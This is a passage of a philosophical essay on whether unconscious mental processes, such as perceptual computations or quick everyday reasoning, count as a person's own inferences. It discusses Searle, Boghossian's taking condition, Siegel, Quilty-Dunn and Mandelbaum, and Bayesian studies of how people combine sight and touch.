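The weak point is how Searle gets to step 6. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, accepts the principle but argues that Searle hasn't established it. Searle may mean only that facts about neurons don't logically imply facts about aspectual shape. Then neurons might still produce aspectual shape by themselves, as a matter of natural law, and there would be no need to mention possible conscious thoughts. Or he may mean that neurons can't produce aspectual shape. But then they couldn't produce it in conscious states either, and Searle says they do. If he says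 that only the neurons behind unconscious states lack this power, he assumes what he set out to prove.

Ludwig thinks Searle should have asked what makes an unconscious state one person's and not another's, which is much closer to the question of ownership. The obvious answer, that the state is in the person's brain and affects what she thinks and does, would make the disparity hers too, so anyone who wants to exclude it needs a stricter answer. Ludwig thinks pressing the question would lead to something like the connection principle, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

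The meaning of "in principle" is also unclear. Searle considers people whose brains have exactly the configuration that amounts to wanting water in everyone else, but who can't become conscious of the desire. He replies that something must be blocking it, so it is still accessible in principle. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, imagine a pill that would let people introspect the processes by which they learn and use language, and point out that cognitive scientists needn't deny that such a pill is possible. If it is, a defender of unconscious rules could borrow Searle's reply and say that something normally blocks our awareness of them, and the principle would then exclude very little.

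Fodor and Lepore mainly object that no version of the principle is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. If it requires only that *some* state with the same content could be conscious, linguistic rules already satisfy it, because linguists consciously think about the rules they attribute to speakers. If it requires that the same individual state could have been conscious, it may be false. When people have a word on the tip of their tongue, their guesses tend to share its first letter, number of syllables and stress pattern. Remembering the word has quite different effects, and may be a different event from the unconscious state behind those guesses, just as a particular whisper perhaps couldn't have been a shout.

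Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical. It leaves open a looser test, on which a state is the viewer's own if she could easily come to have a conscious thought with the same content. But the result of this test would depend on what she knows. After a course on vision, she could easily think about retinal disparity, and it would be strange if the course had made her visual system's computations her own.

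### Why people chose the stockings

If people have to be aware of their reasoning for it to be theirs, it matters how much of it they are aware of. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their responses mostly by relying on general ideas about plausible causes. On this view, someone can explain their response correctly without having observed anything that an onlooker couldn't guess.

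In the best-known example, researchers asked passers-by in a shopping mall to judge either four different nightgowns or four identical pairs of stockings. As *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts, the researchers found by accident that people preferred items on the right. Passers-by chose the rightmost pair of stockings about four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone who heard the suggestion that it had influenced them rejected it.

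But the shoppers may not have got their reasons wrong. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. Suppose a shopper works from left to right, compares each pair with the best so far, and tends to prefer the later pair when she can't tell them apart. Then she is choosing by apparent quality, as she says, even though the difference she thinks she has found doesn't exist. The bias may also depend on the setting. In *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani note reports that people favour the middle as well as the right. To investigate which bias is more likely, they studied how diners took chopsticks from three bins in a campus cafeteria and how shoppers took identical products from supermarket shelves.

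Another problem with using the stockings as evidence about inference is that being on the right is a fact about the stockings, not an attitude of the shopper's. If their position influenced her directly, she was unaware of a *cause* of her choice, but this doesn't show that she was unaware of a premise.

Experiments on "choice blindness" show that people sometimes explain choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues described the first in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice, but three times per participant they used sleight of hand to substitute the other photograph. Participants detected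 at most about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases they gave reasons for choosing the woman they had rejected, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only she had. The same group later found similar effects with the taste of jam, the smell of tea and people's answers to moral questions.

Someone who praises the earrings in a photograph she didn't choose isn't reporting why she made her choice. But she may have known why when she made it, then missed the swap and looked for something to like about the face in front of her. The experiments therefore show that people can make up a reason without noticing, not that they do so every time they explain themselves.

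In the study that bears most directly on inference, the hidden influence is itself an attitude. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed people a videotaped interview in which the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent, was either warm or cold. People who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. Participants didn't think their general opinion of him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold interview thought instead that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less.

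These participants could report that they disliked the instructor and that his accent annoyed them, but they were wrong about how the two were connected. Harman's jurors were in a similar position. What passes the test therefore depends on what someone has to be aware of. If she only has to be aware of the attitudes an inference starts and ends with, the halo effect and the jurors' verdicts can pass, and the computation of the mug's size fails. If she also has to be aware that one attitude is based on the other, much ordinary human reasoning won't belong to the reasoner. If Harman is right that people are conscious of only some of the results of their reasoning, a test that required awareness of the process itself would exclude even careful proofs.

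That consequence seems unacceptable. Suppose an employer turns down an applicant because her accent makes him doubt her competence, but sincerely says he did so because she lacked experience. People would normally say that the doubt was his and blame him for acting on it, rather than excuse him on the ground that part of his brain had made the decision.

Searle can accept that people misreport their reasons, because his connection principle requires only that an unconscious mental state *could* become conscious. He describes a man who crawls around on the floor after a hypnotist orders him to, and who explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle says the man is unconsciously obeying the order and the reason he gives isn't the real one. So evidence of misreporting counts heavily against a test based on what people can actually report, but much less against the connection principle.

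### Beliefs that don't meet

The integration test has trouble with beliefs that are clearly a person's own but that the person never combines. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true, as a sketch would show anyone, but Lewis had used different ones on different occasions.

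Stich's test can survive this example, since he requires only that beliefs have many *potential* connections, not that people draw every inference open to them. Lewis would probably have noticed his mistake as soon as someone asked him to draw a map. But no request will make the speaker combine *r* with her belief about Chomsky unless she first learns *r* in some other way, and then she has a new belief.

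Other cases are harder to classify. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Gendler described people who step onto a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon, believing it will hold them but trembling as if it won't. Some philosophers treat what such a person sincerely says as her belief, and whatever makes her tremble as something cruder. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* disputes this contrast, arguing that the states people express in words are less sophisticated than one might suppose and that non-verbal states are more so. Both kinds of state fall somewhat short of standards such as Stich's, so they are equally good candidates for belief. One could also attribute the fear to a part of the person. In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson notes that philosophers have used both personal and sub-personal approaches to states whose content people can't articulate.

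Perceptual illusions raise a different difficulty, because they are integrated with a person's beliefs in only one direction. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, as one would expect if vision is one of Fodor's input systems, closed to what she believes. But she can use the way they look in reasoning about almost anything. For example, she can conclude that whoever drew them did a good job, or that she would win a bet with a friend who hadn't measured them.

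The lines look unequal to the viewer and she can say so, so their look is hers even though it isn't integrated in both directions. Integration in both directions is therefore a better test of whether a state is a belief than of whether it belongs to the person. It does support the earlier suggestion that if a viewer infers anything, she infers only that things are as they look, because her other beliefs can prevent only that step.

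### How much integration is enough

Integration comes in degrees. Stich says only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated, and he thinks a state represents something to the extent that it resembles the corresponding belief, with no minimum resemblance. One might try to measure integration by taking some information *p* and 100 unrelated conclusions, teaching a person that if *p* then *q* for each conclusion *q*, and seeing whether she comes to believe *q*. She might draw nearly all of the conclusions if *p* is that the shop closes at six, but she would draw none if *p* is the rule *r*.

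But the score depends on the list. The state that registers disparity would score high if the 100 conclusions were about which objects look nearer, and very low if they were about politics or tea. Lewis's belief about the street would score high on most lists but low on one about railways. A separate question is how many other beliefs could lead her to *p* or make her give it up. A state is integrated with some beliefs, in one direction or both, and this can't be captured in a single number.

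Concepts don't provide a sharp boundary either. A child may know that poison makes people ill without knowing that the dose matters, and she may acquire the concept of poison gradually rather than at a particular moment.

The yes-or-no question still has clear answers in some cases, just as London is clearly not a village even though no exact number of houses turns a village into a town. The viewer can reason from her belief that the mug is large because it can combine with almost anything else she thinks, which the state that registers disparity can't do. For Hess's men and the visitors on the walkway, there may be no further fact about ownership once we know which connections exist. If an inference has to be the believer's own to justify her belief, then in cases like these it may be indeterminate whether the inference justifies the belief.

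In such cases it is more informative to ask which of a person's beliefs can change the state. If a nervous visitor stops trembling when she is told how thick the glass is, her fear responds to at least some of her reasons, and it makes sense to argue with her about it. If she goes on trembling however much she learns about glass, there may be no more point in arguing with her about her fear than about how the Müller-Lyer lines look to her.

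## Whether inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion

Even when someone's beliefs could combine in an inference, she may get from one to another without inferring anything. Suppose a commuter glances out of the window while talking on the phone. She comes to believe that it is wet outside and then, without noticing any step, that it rained in the night. Suppose also that it rains on 30% of nights, and that the street is wet on 95% of mornings after rain but on only 5% of other mornings, when a lorry has washed it. Then the probability that it rained, given that the street is wet, is

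(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

If she knew that the lorry had just come by, and that it comes whatever the weather, the wet street would not be evidence of rain, and the probability would go back to 30%.

In a variant of the case, she has spent weeks playing a word game in which "wet" and "rain" always come up together. She sees that it is wet outside, the word "wet" brings "rain" to mind, and she finds herself believing that it rained. She has the same two true beliefs in the same order, but this time she seems not to have inferred anything.

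An account of inference should explain this difference. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, list this first among three demands they describe as widely accepted. A conclusion can follow logically from the premises without being inferred from them. For example, someone who believes *A and B* might come to believe *A* only because *B* makes her think of it.

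The second demand is that an account allow for bad inferences. If the commuter reasons "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it must have rained", she commits a fallacy, but she is still inferring. The third is that an account explain why inferring is something a thinker does, not just something that happens in her.

### Boghossian's condition

In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) starts from an example in which he wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes quick, automatic thinking (System 1) from effortful thinking (System 2). Boghossian places his example between the two, at "System 1.5". It is quick and takes little attention, but he regards it as conscious and voluntary.

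Even an inference like this one has to meet what Boghossian calls the taking condition. As Smithies states it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, someone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this.

The condition is supposed to meet all three demands. The word-game player's belief that it rained doesn't come from taking the wet street to support it, so she hasn't inferred it. People can mistakenly take premises to support a conclusion, so bad inferences are possible. And if the thinker draws the conclusion because of how she regards her evidence, it makes sense to say that *she* drew it.

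In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) explains that he wants a notion this strong because he thinks the kind of inference that matters to the theory of knowledge makes the premises the thinker's basis for her conclusion. That basis can be good or bad, and she is responsible for how well she reasoned. Her digestion can also be good or bad, but nobody holds her responsible for it, except indirectly. Boghossian concludes that inferring must be a mental action that the thinker controls. He therefore excludes the visual system's computations and doubts that animals make such inferences.

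One piece of evidence for the taking condition is that "so" or "therefore" always seems appropriate before a conclusion, however quickly someone reached it. Another is that it would be very odd to say "It's wet outside, so it rained, but its being wet is no reason to think that it rained." This resembles G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it." *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that a theory of inference should have to explain this oddness, and that this is a better test than whether the theory satisfies the taking condition. This test seems fairer, since a theory could pass it without assuming that every inference involves taking the premises to support the conclusion.

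### Achilles and the Tortoise

The obvious way to understand taking is as a further belief. The commuter believes that it is wet outside, and she also believes that its being wet supports the conclusion that it rained. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why this is a problem. In his story, Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a simple argument:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
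- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but says he doesn't yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept this too and writes it down as C. The Tortoise agrees, then points out that he hasn't accepted that if A, B *and* C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds that as D. The Tortoise can ask for another premise however many Achilles adds.

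If the commuter needs to believe that the wet street supports rain, she also seems to need to believe that the wet street and this first belief *together* support rain, and so on. In *Inference without Regress*, the difficulty is that whatever knowledge a thinker uses to judge that her premises support her conclusion seems to be part of what supports it, so she needs further knowledge.

Boghossian divides the problem into two questions. The first is how a thinker comes to take her premises to support her conclusion. If she infers that they do, that inference will need a taking of its own. The second is how her taking leads her to the conclusion, since it shouldn't do so through another inference. Answering only one question leaves the other regress in place.

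### What taking could be, if not a belief

One reply is that taking the premises to support the conclusion consists in following a rule. Ludwig and Munroe say such rules have the form "if conditions C hold, you may (or must) believe A". The commuter's rule might be "if it is wet outside and you know of no other cause, you may believe that it rained." Ludwig and Munroe attribute to Boghossian's earlier paper the view that anyone who follows a rule of inference already takes the premises to support the conclusion.

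But the rule is general, and if she has to work out that it applies to this morning's case, she has to make an inference before she can make any. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, report that Boghossian responded by treating rule-following as "an unanalyzable primitive", something that can't be explained in simpler terms.

Boghossian is interested in reasoning where the thinker is aware, or could become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. For this kind of reasoning, he rejects the proposal to stop the regress by saying that the rule operates sub-personally, as rules in the visual system do. Crispin Wright (2012) agrees that appealing to sub-personal rules doesn't help as long as the taking condition is kept, presumably because a rule that operates only in a part of the thinker doesn't make the taking hers. But Wright concludes that philosophers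 should drop the condition. If they keep it, the commuter's unnoticed transition can be an inference only if she could become aware of why she made it.

In 2018, Boghossian answered his two questions separately. He held that a thinker comes to take premises to support a conclusion through an intuition, a "vivid intellectual impression" that whenever premises of that form are true, the conclusion must be true. She doesn't infer this, so the first regress doesn't arise. To answer the second question, he compared taking with a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. This general intention guides each stroke without her inferring anything from it.

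The intuition reply works better for deduction than for the commuter's inference. A wet street doesn't guarantee rain, and she learned from experience that the two usually go together. Boghossian can say that she derives her taking from more basic ones, though it isn't obvious which. It also seems odd to have a vivid impression without noticing it. For quick inferences, he says that the taking is *tacit*, meaning that it guides the thinker without being conscious at the time. He compares it to unlocking a phone by fingerprint. People first learn the steps explicitly, then carry them out while thinking about other things, and try to recall the rule when the phone doesn't respond.

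An unconscious process could involve tacit taking in this sense. If the commuter hears about the lorry and says "Oh, I assumed only rain could have done that", we can reasonably think that something like that assumption was guiding her all along.

It is less reasonable if taking is only a *disposition* to regard the step as justified, a possibility that Ludwig and Munroe also allow. If the word-game player is asked why she thinks it rained, she will probably say "because it's wet outside", and she'll agree that this is good evidence. She therefore has the disposition, even though the word game produced her belief. To distinguish her from the first commuter, a defender has to add that the disposition, or whatever underlies it, helped to produce the belief. This fits the taking condition, which says that the thinker draws her conclusion *because* of the taking. But then evidence that someone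 would endorse a step isn't enough to show that she inferred anything.

In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea (2024) proposes that the appreciation that a conclusion follows is an epistemic feeling, such as a sense that the step is right. This requires more of the thinker than just going through the process, but less than a belief about evidence. The feeling separates the two commuters only if it responds to the evidence and not just to how easily the second thought comes to mind, since a well-practised word association might also feel right.

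The tennis comparison raises a broader doubt. If a taking can lead to a conclusion without further inference, perhaps a premise can do so without a taking. Smithies argues that the taking condition can't plausibly explain all the inferential knowledge that people ordinarily credit themselves with, and that we can understand inference without it. He doesn't claim that the condition is incoherent.

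### Siegel on inference without reckoning

The philosopher Susanna Siegel develops an alternative of this kind in *Inference without Reckoning*. She uses "reckoning" for what Boghossian calls taking, and argues that people often infer without being able to tell what they are responding to. In one of her examples, you are in a queue at the post office and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her facial expressions and how she handles the packages, but you couldn't say so.

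In another of Siegel's examples, you normally eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you stop after one and decide that it's yucky. It is salty and greasy, it reminds you of someone you dislike who loves pepperoni, and you have begun to find arguments against eating meat persuasive. You are not thinking about any of this. Siegel considers these to be inferences because the conclusion can be better or worse depending on what led to it. Your dislike of that person is a poor reason to dislike the pizza, and the moral arguments may be a better one.

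A defender of the taking requirement could weaken it in two ways. The first is to require only that you reckon that *some* features or other of the clerk show that she is kind. Siegel replies that the clerk's particular tone and manner led you to your conclusion, not this vague thought. The second is to say that you reckon that those particular features support the conclusion, but have no way of discovering that you do. This is consistent with the case, but Siegel finds it hard to say what it adds to the fact that you responded to the features.

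The objection is strong against anyone who thinks inferring requires access to the reasoning. People similarly hold an employer responsible for doubting an applicant's competence because of her accent, even though he can't identify what led him to that conclusion. The objection is weaker against the view that the taking can be tacit. Boghossian could say that you tacitly take a warm tone to indicate kindness, but this reply is harder to defend given his requirement that a thinker be able to become aware of why she moves from one belief to another.

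Siegel suggests instead that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information. A person who makes an association responds only to a concept, regardless of the information in the thought that contains it. If "salt" makes you think of "pepper", it will do so whether you are thinking that the soup needs salt or that salt stops cars from skidding. We can therefore test whether the commuter inferred that it rained by changing the thought in which "wet" occurs. In the word-game version, "the towel is wet" or even "it isn't wet outside" should also make her think of rain. In the original version, these thoughts wouldn't have that effect, because she came to believe that it rained in response to the information that it was wet outside.

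Responding badly to information also differs from failing to respond to it. Siegel describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people had to pick up tall yellow blocks and put them to one side. Sometimes a block shrank after a participant picked it up. Many participants put it with the tall ones anyway, even though they were looking straight at it. If they took in its new size, which Siegel assumes for the sake of the example, they bypassed this information rather than reasoning badly from it. Someone who noticed that the block looked short and concluded for no good reason that it was tall would be making a bad inference.

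The drawback of the view is that Siegel doesn't analyse the distinctive response, and she doubts that any other psychological notion can explain it. Boghossian similarly ended up leaving rule-following unanalysed, so it is hard to object to Siegel's account on this ground without also objecting to his.

### Jack's angry face

Siegel also applies the idea to perception. In *(Ir)rational perception* (2017), she describes Jill, who fears for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. His expression is neutral, but her fear makes his face look angry to her, and she believes what she sees. It's hard to know what else she should believe, since she doesn't know that her fear affected how he looks. Yet if she now feels surer that he is angry, her groundless fear has been confirmed by an experience it produced.

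Siegel's solution is that Jill's experience is itself the conclusion of an inference from her fearful suspicion. A conclusion from a badly supported premise is badly supported, so her experience gives her less reason to believe that Jack is angry than seeing an angry face normally would. Siegel therefore holds that the experience, as well as the belief, can be irrational. In *Inference and Experience*, she acknowledges that the taking condition challenges this proposal. The inference would happen outside Jill's awareness, so it's hard to see how Jill could be taking her suspicion to support the way Jack looks to her.

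Others object that an experience is the wrong kind of thing to be a conclusion. *Experience and Epistemic Structure* indirectly attributes this view to John McDowell and Ernest Sosa. On this view, people draw conclusions and can be judged by rational norms for doing so, but experiences just come to them. Siegel can reply that many beliefs also come to people without their deciding to hold them, such as the commuter's belief that it had rained.

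A bigger problem is that not every influence on experience is an inference. A drug might make Jack look angry to Jill, and her fear might work the same way, or it might direct her attention. In one of Siegel's own examples, you look out for pelicans because you believe there are some nearby, but your belief that you see one comes from seeing it, not from your earlier belief. If Jill's fear only makes her stare at the set of Jack's jaw, she hasn't inferred how he looks.

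It would help to know whether Jack's face still looks angry to Jill after a trusted friend tells her that he isn't. If it then looks neutral, her experience responds to her reasons, at least to some extent. If it still looks angry, the case resembles the Müller-Lyer lines, which look unequal even to people who have measured them, and her fear seems to have caused the experience without giving her a premise for it. And if vision is as closed to other information as Fodor thought, cases like Jill's may not occur at all. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Siegel's book *The Rationality of Perception* raises a similar worry. Siegel argues that experiences *could* be rational or irrational and leaves it to psychologists to discover whether human minds work that way, and the reviewer questions what follows from the mere possibility.

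Siegel's argument doesn't extend to the disparity in the mug example. She sets aside inferences from states of early vision that can't justify beliefs. Unlike the registration of disparity, Jill's suspicion is clearly an attitude of hers.

### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum approach inference from psychology and leave justification out of their definition. They define a *bare inferential transition* by the form of the thoughts involved. A transition from one state to another is inferential if:

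1. both states have parts arranged in a structure, as a sentence does;
2. a rule built into the mind's architecture links states with the first structure to states with the second; and
3. nothing else intervenes to cause the transition.

On this account, a rule is built into a mind if, barring interference from outside the psychological system, a thought that fits the rule's first half leads to a thought that fits its second. The thinker doesn't need to represent the rule to move from the premises to the conclusion, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise. The Tortoise can keep asking for premises because he treats the rule as one more thing to accept.

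Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support the account with experiments on unconscious reasoning. In one, Reverberi and colleagues showed people a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds between masking images, too briefly for them to see it consciously. The flashed "p" made people quicker to process "q", but a flashed "q" didn't make them quicker to process "p". An association between the two ideas wouldn't obviously produce this asymmetry.

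Another example is a student who goes through a humiliating initiation to join a fraternity and comes to like it more than someone who joined without one. Association should attach his bad feelings to the fraternity. A better explanation is that he believes that he isn't stupid and that only a stupid person would go through this for a mediocre group, so he concludes that the group is excellent. The effect disappears in people who have a low opinion of themselves, as we would expect if they lack the first premise.

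On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the commuter's transition from "it is wet outside" to "it rained" isn't inferential unless she also uses a thought such as "if it is wet outside, it rained", because its logical form doesn't guarantee the conclusion. If her brain has a built-in routine that takes her from wet to rain, the transition is neither an association nor an inference, because the rule is about weather, not the structure of thoughts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say the same of rules in early vision. The commuter's reasoning is probable reasoning, as is most of what Harman called inference. They hope to treat such reasoning in a similar way by adding a means of computing probabilities, but they only sketch how.

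They also propose an experimental way to tell inference from association. Reasons can change an inference, but an association weakens only when someone repeatedly meets one item without the other, or when new training replaces it. This distinguishes the two commuters only if the experimenter chooses the right intervention. A month of wet streets on dry mornings would weaken the word association, but it would also be excellent evidence that wet streets don't indicate rain, so the first commuter would stop drawing the conclusion too. A single remark about the lorry is a better test, because it should stop her inference and leave the word-game player's association intact.

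Real cases may be harder to classify. Someone who has inferred rain from wet streets for years may also have come to associate the two, and either the inference or the association could produce her belief on a given morning. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* argues that transitions plausibly fall on a continuum, from merely causal ones to conscious inferences expressed in language. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that much thinking isn't inference, and they write in *Non-Inferential Transitions* that inference may account for only a small part of mental life.

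They think that a built-in rule already provides an implicit form of taking. They say the explicit form also requires the thinker to be disposed to endorse the transition, that is, to think "this, *therefore* that". They imagine a logician who rejects the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", but whose mind still follows it when she thinks about apples. On their account, she infers that the apples are coloured but doesn't explicitly take her premises to support this.

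This is an appealing description of the logician, but it doesn't fully satisfy the requirement that inferring be something a thinker does. In a note, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the person follows a built-in rule or only a part of her does. They suggest, without arguing for it, that perhaps the person does, since thinking is something people do even when they can't help it.

### Reflection, plovers and the lowest bounds of inference

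Hilary Kornblith thinks philosophers have been too impressed by conscious deliberation. In *Our Rational Nature*, Kornblith (2019) describes choosing a topic for a seminar. Three possibilities occur to him, and he weighs them. But he could teach many other topics, and if the three had come to mind at random, the best of them might still be a poor choice. Some process he isn't aware of must have picked out serious candidates, and his decision is rational partly because of it.

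Kornblith argues that when people do reflect on their reasoning, they reconstruct it instead of observing it, which can mislead them. He uses Harman's example of a man who mistakenly believes there is a candle ahead of him. Asked why he believed this, the man might mention the normal connection between how things look and how they are. But small children and animals make the same mistake without having the concepts of appearance and reality, so some simpler process must produce their belief. Kornblith thinks the same process probably produces the belief in adults, and that the premise about appearance and reality plays no part in it. If so, that premise isn't the man's reason for his belief, even if he sincerely says it is.

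This shows that an inference someone describes afterwards may not be the one she made, which is the problem with the word-game player's answer. Some adults may still use such a premise, since a skill can work differently once someone acquires new concepts.

Boghossian discusses Kornblith's minimal account of reasoning. A frog will keep snapping at lead pellets as if they were flies, no matter how many roll past. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this when an animal it has learned is harmless approaches. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning because its representations interact "on the basis of their content".

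Boghossian objects that associations can meet this standard. He imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world." The content of the first thought triggers the second, but he isn't treating his fun as evidence of suffering. Siegel adds that whether the depressive is inferring depends on how one fills in the story, since he might be inferring from something like "my having fun is an anomaly."

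Taken literally, Kornblith's formula may also include the word-game player, since the contents of her thoughts help explain why one follows the other. The plover example suggests a stricter reading, because the bird combines what it sees with what it has learned. By that standard the first commuter is reasoning, since news of the lorry would stop her, and the word-game player isn't. But Kornblith would be wary of making this a definition. He thinks the nature of inference depends on how the mind works, which nobody yet knows. If psychologists found that all thought consists of associations, one could say that there is no inference, or that inference isn't what people expected.

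In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds*, Cameron Buckner looks for the minimum a creature needs to infer rationally, and argues against the traditional view that it needs language. His account is about practical inference, reasoning that leads to action, which he treats as fundamentally a judgement about what kind of situation one is in. An animal can make this judgement based on how closely the situation resembles others it has encountered. The judgement can be justified if the features the animal compares are good guides in its environment, even though it can't say what they are.

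One can extend this to the commuter's belief. On mornings after rain, the roofs and parked cars are wet as well as the road. If she sees water on all of them, the scene closely resembles those mornings, and she believes that it rained. If only the road is wet, the resemblance is weaker. The word-game player would think of rain in both cases.

Buckner also argues that animals can be sensitive to how good such a match is, and that this gives them some control over judgements whose workings they can't inspect. For example, a commuter who sees a wet road and dry roofs might hesitate and look again before deciding whether to water the garden, without knowing what made her hesitate. Boghossian denied that animals infer because he doubted that they could have done otherwise, and this kind of control is a reason to question that doubt.

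## Whether a part of the mind can make inferences of its own

If the viewer didn't infer the mug's size, perhaps her visual system did. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which people's perceptual judgements follow Bayes' rule closely enough for psychologists to predict them to within a few millimetres. Bayes' rule specifies how much a reasoner should change her opinion given new evidence, so a process that follows it looks more like reasoning than one that only multiplies a distance by a tangent.

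### Combining sight and touch

Suppose someone looks at a wooden block while holding it between finger and thumb. It looks 50 mm tall but feels 56 mm tall. Neither sense is exact. If she judged the block many times by sight alone, her estimates would have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and by touch alone the standard deviation would be 2 mm. If the two kinds of error are independent and follow a bell curve, and no height is more likely than another beforehand, then the best estimate is an average that weights each sense by the inverse of its variance (the square of the standard deviation):

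weight of sight = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.8

weight of touch = (1/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.2

height = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 56 = 51.2 mm

The variance of this estimate is (1 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.9 mm. The combined estimate is therefore slightly more precise than sight alone, even though touch is the less precise sense.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine the senses in this way. Four people who didn't know the experiment's purpose judged the height of a horizontal bar, which averaged 55 mm. They saw the bar in a three-dimensional display of random dots and felt it through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb as a solid bar would. Because the bar was simulated, the experimenters could make its visible height differ from the height people felt. They could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

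They first measured each sense separately. By touch, people could reliably tell two bars apart if the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of about 4% when the display was clear and 20% when it was noisiest. Since these thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, the rule predicts a weight for sight of about 0.82 with the clear display and 0.15 with the noisiest one.

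People then saw and felt a bar at the same time, with the seen and felt heights differing by up to 6 mm, and compared it with a bar whose seen and felt heights were the same. Ernst and Banks worked out how much weight each sense had from when the two bars seemed equally tall. The weights were close to the predicted ones, and touch gained weight over sight as the display got noisier. People also distinguished heights about as finely as the rule predicts for the two senses together.

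The four participants could not have done this by deliberately choosing a value between what they saw and what they felt, because none of them noticed that the two conflicted. The noise also changed at random from trial to trial, so the weights had to change within the one second that each bar was presented.

Vision scientists have since found similar results in related tasks. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) say that earlier studies found nearly optimal combination of sight and touch when the seen and felt objects were in the same place. Helbig and Ernst (2007) extended the test from size to shape in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*.

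The match has limits. Ernst and Banks thought that people might discount one of the senses if the two disagreed by much more than the 11% they had tested. Other researchers, including Rahnev and Denison in 2018, have documented perceptual judgements that seem to violate Bayesian rules. Some of these may still have a Bayesian explanation. For example, when two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, although an assumption that large things are heavy should make the larger one feel heavier. A model published in 2016 explains this on the assumption that people estimate the objects' density.

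Explanations like this raise the worry that a theorist can always find some Bayesian model that fits. The experiment with the bars avoids this because the experimenters calculated the weights from judgements made with each sense alone before looking at the combined judgements.

### Probabilities in the perceptual system

In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), the philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that when a Bayesian model of perception explains a range of findings well, we have good reason to think that the mind really contains states that assign probabilities to hypotheses, and that these states change roughly as the model describes. Instrumentalists disagree and treat the models only as useful tools for predicting what people will perceive. Rescorla classes *Bayes in the Brain*, by Colombo and Seriès, as instrumentalist.

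The philosopher Ned Block defends instrumentalism by citing an experiment on pea plants. The experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, which was steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful on average, and more in the variable pot when they were scarce. This is a sensible way to handle risk, since a plant that would starve on the average level has little to lose by taking a chance. But a pea plant has no nervous system and presumably doesn't represent any probabilities. Block suggests that evolution might have produced a visual system that also behaves in a Bayesian way without representing probabilities.

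Rescorla replies that nobody has a detailed Bayesian model of the roots that explains several findings at once, the way some models of perception do. He also points out that people's judgements shift with recent experience. In one virtual-reality experiment, people travelled a certain distance and then tried to reproduce it. Their attempts were biased towards the average distance for that session, although they received almost no feedback on their accuracy. This makes sense if people have a *prior*, a set of probabilities they assign to distances before each trip, and update it as they go. An instrumentalist can describe the shift but has no particular reason to expect it.

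This is a good argument that people have internal states that work like probabilities, but it doesn't show whose probabilities they are. Ludwig and Munroe quote a 2015 passage in which Rescorla says that the perceptual system, not the thinker herself, carries out the inferences. A painter may notice the light that reaches her eye from a wall, for example, but she has no access to the inference from her retinal stimulation to the wall's colour.

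Rescorla doesn't try to say what it would take for a perceptual system to believe something to a certain degree. Like most scientists who use these models, he treats degrees of belief as a basic notion that needs no definition. That is reasonable when the aim is to explain people's judgements, but it leaves open whether the visual system has degrees of belief about height or only contains states that one can usefully describe with the same mathematics.

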